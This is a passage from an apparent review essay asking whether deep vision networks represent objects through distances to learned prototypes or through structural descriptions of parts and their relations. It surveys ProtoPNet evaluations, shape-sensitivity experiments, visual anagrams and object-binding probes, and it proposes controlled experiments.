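Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary classifiers built on the same six networks. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 points higher, with VGG-19, to 3.5 points lower, with ResNet-152. Prototypes are evidently enough for good accuracy on this task. But the comparison doesn't show how an ordinary network works, because training shaped ProtoPNet's activations to suit its prototypes. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) similarly argues that when models of this kind train their prototypes and features together, we can't tell how much each contributes.

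Other methods extract prototypes from a classifier that has already been trained. *OPAL* (2026) describes one by Tan and colleagues that breaks the final layer into part prototypes without changing the classifier's predictions. This method is more relevant to whether ordinary networks use prototypes. But if the prototype description gives exactly the same predictions as the original one, we can't tell from the predictions which description is right.

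### Do the patches look like the prototypes?

ProtoPNet's explanations have the form "this patch looks like that prototype". In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked people whether they agreed with such explanations. The researchers trained six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and related animals. Online participants judged whether each prototype marked a sensible part of the object, and whether the patch that matched it showed the same thing. They also guessed the network's decision from its ten most active prototypes.

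| Network | Prototype marks a sensible part | Patch resembles the prototype | People guess the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

Even for the best network, people saw a resemblance in fewer than half the cases, although Davoodi and colleagues had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each decision. A small distance between activation vectors evidently doesn't guarantee that two patches look alike to people. Participants still scored highly at guessing the network's decision, but they saw a class number beside each prototype, so they could add up the evidence without finding any of the matches convincing.

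ProtoPool is the most relevant of these networks to Edelman's theory because its categories share prototypes. It had 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only the ten most active, 12% of its decisions stayed the same, and keeping 100 raised this to 39%. The network therefore depends on a pattern across many prototypes, as Chorus does, and this seems to make its decisions hard for people to follow. If ordinary networks used a code like this, showing the few nearest prototypes would explain their decisions poorly too.

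### Does the similarity come from the highlighted patch?

ProtoPNet draws a box around the part of the photograph that matches a prototype. But the activation vector for a patch also depends on pixels outside the box, because each layer combines information from neighbouring positions. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much those pixels affect the similarity score. For each bird photograph, they drew the box for the most active prototype. They then made small changes to the pixels outside the box, chosen to reduce the similarity to that prototype as much as possible.

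If the explanation were accurate, these changes would have no effect. In ProtoPNet, the similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. The similarity fell by 11.2% in ProtoPool, 6.5% in ProtoTree and 3.4% in TesNet. These are worst cases, since ordinary changes to the background would rarely be so well suited to lowering the similarity.

Part of ProtoPNet's large drop may come from its similarity formula, which is very steep near the prototype. With the constant ε at 0.0001, increasing the squared distance from 0 to 0.01 halves the similarity. TesNet instead projects each patch's vector onto the prototype's, which is a linear operation. TesNet remained just as robust when Sacha and colleagues removed the special terms from its training, so they suspected that the projection made it robust.

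They also reduced this problem by hiding random rectangles in the training images and penalizing the network if a prototype's similarity map changed when they removed everything outside the active region. In ProtoPNet, this reduced the fall in similarity from 23.7% to 1.7% without lowering accuracy on normal images. Networks that use prototypes therefore don't have to produce misleading boxes. But ordinary networks don't have this training, so a heat map of their distances could easily be misplaced in the same way.

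Newer designs address related problems. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) limits how far a small change in the image can move the activation vector. Without this limit, a guarantee that a decision is stable around a prototype covers changes to the activations but not to the image. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) proposes geometric constraints to keep prototypes from all settling on the same distinctive region, as when ten prototypes for a bird class all represent its beak. *Diverse by Design* (2026) gives each prototype its own attention map and measures how much the prototypes overlap, which it says earlier work had failed to do.

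The choice of distance is also changing. About half of the 14 prototype networks that Li and colleagues list use Euclidean distance, and several others use cosine similarity. *Geodesic Prototype Matching via Diffusion Maps for Interpretable Fine-Grained Recognition* (2025) instead measures distance along routes through the data, so two patches are close if many similar patches connect them. An ordinary network might also have prototypes that depend on this kind of distance, and a test based on straight-line distance could miss them.

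### Using attribution on an ordinary network

Attribution could connect prototypes to regions of the image, which probes and similarity matrices can't do. Suppose clustering a network's activations for birds gives one centroid among the flying birds and another among the sitting ones. For each new photograph, we could map how much each region contributes to the distance from each centroid. Outstretched wings should bring an image closer mainly to the first centroid, and folded wings or a perch mainly to the second. As a control, we could use the centroids of two random halves of the bird pictures, which should give nearly identical maps.

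The next step is to delete the regions and measure the distances again. Suppose an image of a flying bird has a squared distance of 20 to the flying centroid and 30 to the sitting centroid. If the maps credit the wings with reducing these distances by 15 and 2, deleting the wings should raise them to about 35 and 32, so the sitting centroid would be closer. We should fill the deleted region with the baseline's pixels, since the maps were computed against that baseline. Deleting any region may also move the image away from every centroid, so we would need to delete a low-scoring region of the same size for comparison.

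Success would show that the maps are accurate and that the two centroids depend on different parts of the picture. It wouldn't show that the centroids are special, because accurate maps of the distances to two random points would pass the same test. To find out whether the network uses the prototypes, we have to look at how its later layers respond to the deletions.

The most useful regions for this purpose are those that move an image past a prototype. Suppose the bird prototype is at 4 on a line and a photograph with unusually large wings is at 6. If covering part of the wings brings the image back to 4, a later unit that computes a linear score should respond less, while one that measures closeness to the prototype should respond more. As with shifting the activations directly, the test has to use the response of a single unit.

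Changing the picture, unlike changing the activations directly, ensures that the network can produce the altered vector from an image. But covering a wing changes many activations at once, including some unrelated to the prototype. If both methods gave the same result, it would be unlikely to come from either method's weakness.

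## Do trained vision models represent parts and their relations?

Attribution can show that a network's "mug" score depends on the handle, but not whether the network represents the handle as a part attached to the side of a cylinder. To fit Biederman's theory, the network must represent both the parts and the relations between them. Researchers have tested this by separately changing an object's parts, its outline and the arrangement of its parts, and measuring how trained networks respond. Most of the early results were evidence against such representations. Some newer models are much more sensitive to arrangement, but a model could have this sensitivity without a structural description of the object.

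### Straight or curved

Biederman's theory predicts that a qualitative change, such as from a straight edge to a curved one, matters more than a metric change of the same size. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested this on the image classifiers CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. They used 22 sets of three geons, each with a base geon, a version with a different non-accidental property, and a version that differed only metrically. The metric version was usually further from the base than the non-accidental version was, as measured by pixels or by simple edge filters.

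The order tended to reverse in the networks' activations. In all three networks, the non-accidental version was further from the base more often than the 50% expected by chance, and in some layers it was further for every set. Five simpler models, each with a single layer of hand-designed features, did no better than chance. The networks most often failed by treating a straight main axis and a curved one as similar, although people reliably notice the difference.

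The networks had learned only to label photographs, so non-accidental properties are evidently useful for that task. Kubilius and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't mean the networks divide objects into geons. The result is also compatible with the Chorus of Prototypes, because distances measured in a layer that exaggerates qualitative changes will exaggerate them too. It rules out only a distance code based on something like raw pixels.

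Kubilius and colleagues also used nine invented shapes that combined three outlines (tall, square and wide) with three kinds of surface (spiky, smooth and cube-like). The upper layers grouped the shapes by surface, as people did, whereas comparing their pixels grouped them by outline. But a spike or a smooth curve is visible in a small piece of the image, so a network could group the shapes by surface without representing how their parts fit together.

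### Local contours without global shape

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, separated local contours from overall shape. They chose six black silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one set of images, they rearranged the pieces of each silhouette, which destroyed its overall shape but kept most of its local edges. In another, they kept the overall shape but made the outline serrated. They counted the network's answer as correct if the right label was among its five most probable. Ten people named the rearranged silhouettes and ten others named the serrated ones.

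| Silhouettes | VGG-19 | People, one-second view | People, unlimited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Serrated outline | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The contrast with people is striking, but the test used only six images and one network. Rearranging the pieces did have some effect on VGG-19, since the average probability of the correct label was 2.26 times as high for the intact silhouettes as for the rearranged ones. Besides removing local contours, the serrated edges probably looked like fur, because VGG-19 often labelled the serrated images as poodles and other curly-haired dogs.

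These results fit neither of the main theories in its original form. Rearranging a camel's pieces changes both the relations between its parts and its overall similarity to other animals, so Biederman's theory and Chorus both predict a large effect. VGG-19 behaved as expected of a model that collects local features and mostly ignores where they are. Such a model can also be sensitive to non-accidental properties, many of which are visible locally, so Baker's results are compatible with those of Kubilius and colleagues.

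### Natural parts and changed relations

Even a network that ignores arrangement might divide objects into parts. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested this using an effect from visual search. People find it harder to pick out a broken object among intact copies if the break is at a natural joint than if it cuts through a part. This suggests that an object broken at a joint looks more like the original. Jacob and colleagues measured the same effect in a network with the index

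(dᵤ − dₙ) / (dᵤ + dₙ),

where dᵤ is the distance between the activation vectors of the intact object and one broken at an unnatural place, and dₙ is the distance when the break is natural. If the distances are 6 and 4, the index is 0.2, and a positive value matches human perception.

In VGG-16, the index was positive in some middle layers and negative in later ones. It did not decline this way in an untrained copy, so training must have caused the decline. Jacob and colleagues also tried to predict the distances between whole objects from the distances between their parts. People's judgements are easier to predict from natural parts than from unnatural ones, but in most layers of VGG-16, both kinds of parts predicted the distances about equally well.

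Jacob and colleagues then tested the networks on large shapes made of small shapes, such as a circle made of little squares. People notice a change to the large shape more readily than a change to the small ones. The untrained VGG-16 was also more sensitive to the large shape, but the trained network was more sensitive to the small ones. They suggested that training on ImageNet encourages this, because telling apart its roughly 90 kinds of dog requires attention to detail.

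Four other trained classifiers, from AlexNet to the 152-layer ResNet, also lacked both the natural-part effect and the preference for large shapes. But Jacob and colleagues counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the last fully connected layer. This is a reasonable test of what is available for the final decision, but it could miss part structure that a middle layer represents and later layers discard.

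The most direct test of relations uses objects that John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz designed in 1996. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes how people learned to identify figures made of connected lines and were then tested on two kinds of altered figure. In one kind, a single line moved from above its neighbour to below it, or the reverse. In the other, two lines moved, which changed more pixels but kept every line above, below or beside the same neighbours. In five experiments, people often mistook the figures with unchanged relations for the originals, but rarely mistook those with a changed relation. Convolutional networks trained on the original figures mistook both kinds for the originals.

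Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) extended this comparison in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*. When they precisely controlled how much they deformed each object, the number of changed relations between parts best predicted people's responses, while the networks were equally sensitive to all the changes. Training networks on objects that could be identified only by these relations did not make the networks more sensitive to relations in general.

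The result is good evidence that these networks lacked the kind of structural description Biederman proposed. A plain distance code fits the results better because it would also respond equally to changes of equal size. But many other codes without explicit relations, including a linear one, would do the same, and the experiment did not measure distances to prototypes.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

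All the networks in these experiments were image classifiers, most from before 2017. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models, including several trained in newer ways. The test images were visual anagrams. For example, the same sixteen square pieces make a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

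They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. At each step, the method predicted how to change the image to look more like a wolf in one arrangement and more like an elephant in the other, then combined the two predictions. The two images in each pair contain the same pieces, so a model that uses only the contents of the pieces can't distinguish them.

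A model scores a point only if it classifies both images in a pair correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time (1 in 81).

| Model | How it learned | Accuracy on ImageNet | Both images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | From category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | By matching images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

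The best models came close to human performance. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are both vision transformers with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, so neither factor explains the gap between them. The training method probably matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because SigLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

An older test for shape is to put the texture of one object on the shape of another and check which object the network names. A network can improve on that test just by becoming worse at recognising texture. Doshi and colleagues found that training on images with altered textures greatly increased networks' preference for shape but barely changed their scores on the anagrams.

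A network might also solve the anagrams from clues at the seams between pieces. To check this, BagNet was tested, a network that can use only small areas of an image at a time. Its score stayed near chance, even though some of those areas crossed the seams.

They also tested which connections between patches DINOv2 needed. When they let each patch attend only to patches one or two steps away in a middle layer, the score fell sharply. When they blocked attention only to those nearby patches, the score barely changed. DINOv2's answer therefore depends on information from distant parts of the image. Restricting attention to nearby patches had a smaller effect in the supervised ViT-B/16.

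The best newer models can't be relying on local features alone, which changes the earlier conclusion about global shape. But the anagram results don't favour parts and relations over prototypes, because both accounts predict success. A wolf has different parts from an elephant, and it is also closer to a fox in overall shape. The square pieces aren't parts in Biederman's sense, since a piece that shows a leg in one picture might show part of a trunk in the other. A direct test would be to run DINOv2 and SigLIP on the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, which keep the parts the same and change one relation.

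Progress on three-dimensional shape is also encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether networks represent parts and their relations. None of the networks that Jacob and colleagues tested had people's sensitivity to three-dimensional shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reported the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on 3D perception. These networks learned from sequences of views and information about the viewer's movement. Malhotra and colleagues had argued that people notice relations because they work out which object in the world produced an image. Training on several views rewards something similar, so it would be interesting to test whether these networks are also more sensitive to relations.

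The improvement isn't general. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues used 120,000 images of 3D objects with substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints. People classified them much better than the networks did.

### Which patches belong together?

To describe an object's structure, a model also has to keep its parts separate from those of other objects. If a mug stands next to a bucket, it matters which handle belongs to which. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a probe can tell from two patches' activation vectors, **x** and **y**, whether the patches show the same object. Their most successful probe computes

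σ(**x**ᵀW₁ᵀW₂**y** + b),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that reduce each vector to a shorter list, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability.

Most pairs of patches in the test came from different objects, so always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time. With DINOv2-Large, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, making almost two thirds fewer errors than that baseline. It reached 84.2% with a transformer trained on labels and 82.9% with CLIP, but only 76.3% with MAE, a transformer that learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The ability therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

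A linear probe did much worse. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models encode the relation between patches quadratically, that is, through products of activations. This is weak evidence, because a linear probe is unsuited to detecting whether two patches show the same object, even when each patch's object is encoded in the simplest possible way. Suppose one activation is 1 for every patch of a mug and −1 for every patch of a bucket. The sum for two patches is 2 or −2 if they show the same object and 0 if they don't, so no single cut-off separates the two cases. The product does separate them, since it is 1 for the same object and −1 for different ones.

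A more informative result is that the pairwise probe also beat one that classified each patch by object category and compared the labels, so the activations must contain more than category labels. The pairwise probe could also separate overlapping deer in one photograph. Removing the signal made the model worse at later tasks, which suggests that the model uses it.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that a probe is less likely to group two patches of the same object the further apart they are, although the probability levels off above zero. This held for DINO and CLIP, for two sets of photographs and for three kinds of probe. Probes were also worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Hiding part of an object made no difference once Singal controlled for the object's size.

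This kind of binding differs from that in Hummel and Biederman's network, which linked each part to its relations. A same-object signal can group a handle with its mug, but it doesn't specify whether the handle is on the side or the top. Singal also found that the signal groups parts with the whole object, so something else would have to distinguish the handle from the mug's cylindrical body.

### From part features to a structural description

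We could look for parts among the features found by sparse autoencoders, such as the one Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2. Suppose one feature is active on patches that show handles and another on patches that show cylinders. We would first need to check that the handle feature responds to handles on mugs, buckets and suitcases. If it responds only to mugs, it may be a feature for the whole mug that is strongest at the handle.

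Even a general handle feature would not be a structural description. A mug and a bucket both activate "handle" and "cylinder", so both produce the same list of active features. The patches' positions can distinguish a mug from a bucket, as in Edelman and Intrator's Chorus of Fragments, because the handle feature is active beside the cylinder in a mug and above it in a bucket.

The relation may still be readable, because if a linear probe can recover each patch's height in the image, subtracting one height from another shows which patch is higher. But the researcher, not the network, would be doing the subtraction. To find out whether the network represents the relation itself, we could train a probe to distinguish side handles from top handles on mugs and buckets, then test it on teapots and baskets. Success on the new objects would suggest that the network represents the relation separately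 from the particular parts. We could then change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the network's label changes from "mug" to "bucket".

Part features aren't evidence against prototypes either. The handle feature might respond in proportion to a patch's similarity to a typical handle, which would make it a prototype for a part. Part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet use features like this by design, and can classify birds without representing how a wing attaches to a body.

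### Prediction and experiment

Bowers and colleagues object to choosing between the accounts by finding out which kind of model best predicts brain activity. Their main target is Brain-Score, a collection of tests that rates networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. In one of its datasets, monkeys saw objects that varied in size, position and orientation. Each network receives a single score averaged over all the images, so you can't tell from a high score how the network or the brain handles any of these changes.

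Bowers and colleagues borrow the example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, although their mechanisms have almost nothing in common. To find out whether two systems work alike, researchers have to change one thing at a time and check whether both respond in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues showed that networks can match brain recordings without working like the brain, since their networks did so while relying on a patch that the researchers had added to the images.

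The scores can also be unstable. At the time of the article, Brain-Score's tests of the inferotemporal cortex relied on five studies with three monkeys in total. One network scored 0.783 on one dataset from the primary visual cortex, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, which put it outside the top 110.

Bowers and colleagues also complain that such tests exclude theories like Biederman's, because only models that take photographs as input can be scored. One reasonable reply is that a theory of vision ought eventually to work on photographs, and Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that psychological models can't yet identify objects in them. One of Edelman's objections to Biederman's theory was that geons are difficult to find in real images.

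*Teaching deep networks to see shape* (2024) argues more broadly for deep networks as models of the brain. Researchers can use them to express hypotheses about what individual units compute, how they connect and how experience shapes them. Researchers have also used networks to design images that control the responses of chosen neurons. This is a stronger test than predicting responses to existing photographs, because it checks whether neurons respond as expected to new images. But it doesn't identify which property of the images matters. A network that relied on texture might produce effective images for a neuron tuned to shape, if the images contained both.

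Much of this disagreement disappears if researchers run controlled experiments on networks that can process photographs, as Kubilius, Jacob, Malhotra, Doshi and their colleagues all did. Bowers and colleagues' argument about method applies to new networks as much as to old ones, but their list of failures applies less well to the new ones. They concluded that networks ignore the relations between parts, while the anagram scores show that some newer models are at least highly sensitive to arrangement.

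### Separating distance from structure

An experiment to test whether a model represents objects by their parts or by their distances to prototypes needs images in which the two vary independently. Computer-generated objects suit this better than photographs, because photographed objects with different parts usually also differ in their distances to the prototypes. A researcher can generate thousands of versions of a mug, measure each one's distances to a set of prototypes in a middle layer of the model, and keep a set of versions in which those distances vary independently of the parts.

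Suppose the original mug is 5 units from the mug prototype, 7 from the vase prototype and 9 from the bucket prototype. We measure the change in this list by the ordinary distance between the old and new lists. If a much taller mug is at distances 8, 3 and 9, the change is √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5. The table gives the predicted effect of five changes on a later layer's response under each account.

| Change to the mug | New distances | Change in the list | Distance code | Structural description | Texture-based model |
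|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wider body | 5, 8, 9 | 1 | Small | Little or none | Little or none |
| Handle moved from side to top | 5, 7, 8 | 1 | Small | Large | Little or none |
| Much taller body | 8, 3, 9 | 5 | Large | Little or none | Little or none |
| Much taller body and handle moved to top | 9, 7, 6 | 5 | Large | Large | Little or none |
| New surface pattern | 6, 7, 9 | 1 | Small | None | Large |

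The most informative comparison is between moving a mug's handle and making its body much taller, because the distance code and the structural description predict opposite results. The experiment would need many objects with different parts and relations, since a single mug's handle might be unusual in some other way. People would also need to judge the images to confirm that the changes in relation are visible.

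All the changes should also move the middle layer's activation vector by the same total amount, say 6 units, however much they change its distances to the prototypes. Otherwise, the taller mug might have a larger effect only because it changed the activations more. The analysis would also need random points as a control. Even then, a linear code could produce a result that favours distances, so the researcher would have to follow up such a result by moving activations past a prototype.

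A sensible first step would be to try the design on simulated systems known to use each code, as Inbar and Golan did with their models of typicality.

### Both codes in one model

The experiment might show that distance and structure both matter. For example, moving the handle might have a larger effect than widening the body slightly, and making the body much taller might also have a large effect. These results would be compatible, because a network can use more than one code.

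The codes could be in different layers. In VGG-16, the preference for natural parts appeared in some middle layers and was gone by the end of the network. The codes could also be in different vectors of the same layer. A transformer's patch vectors might carry parts and their positions, while its class token summarises the whole object in a form suited to comparison with prototypes.

A single activation vector could encode both an object's closeness to a centroid and the arrangement of its parts. Li and colleagues model each patch's vector as the sum of two components, one for the patch's features and one for which patches belong with it, and they found the second in a small number of dimensions. Similarly, some directions might place a mug near the mug centroid while others encode where its handle is. In Avidan and colleagues' simulation of DINOv3, most of the variance lay outside the centroid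 directions, which leaves plenty of room for information about parts and their relations.

If the codes occupy separate directions, we could alter them separately. Swapping only the structural directions between a mug and a bucket should change answers about where the handle is, while swapping only the directions that separate the category centroids should change which object the network names. If either swap changed both answers equally, the two codes would probably not be separate.
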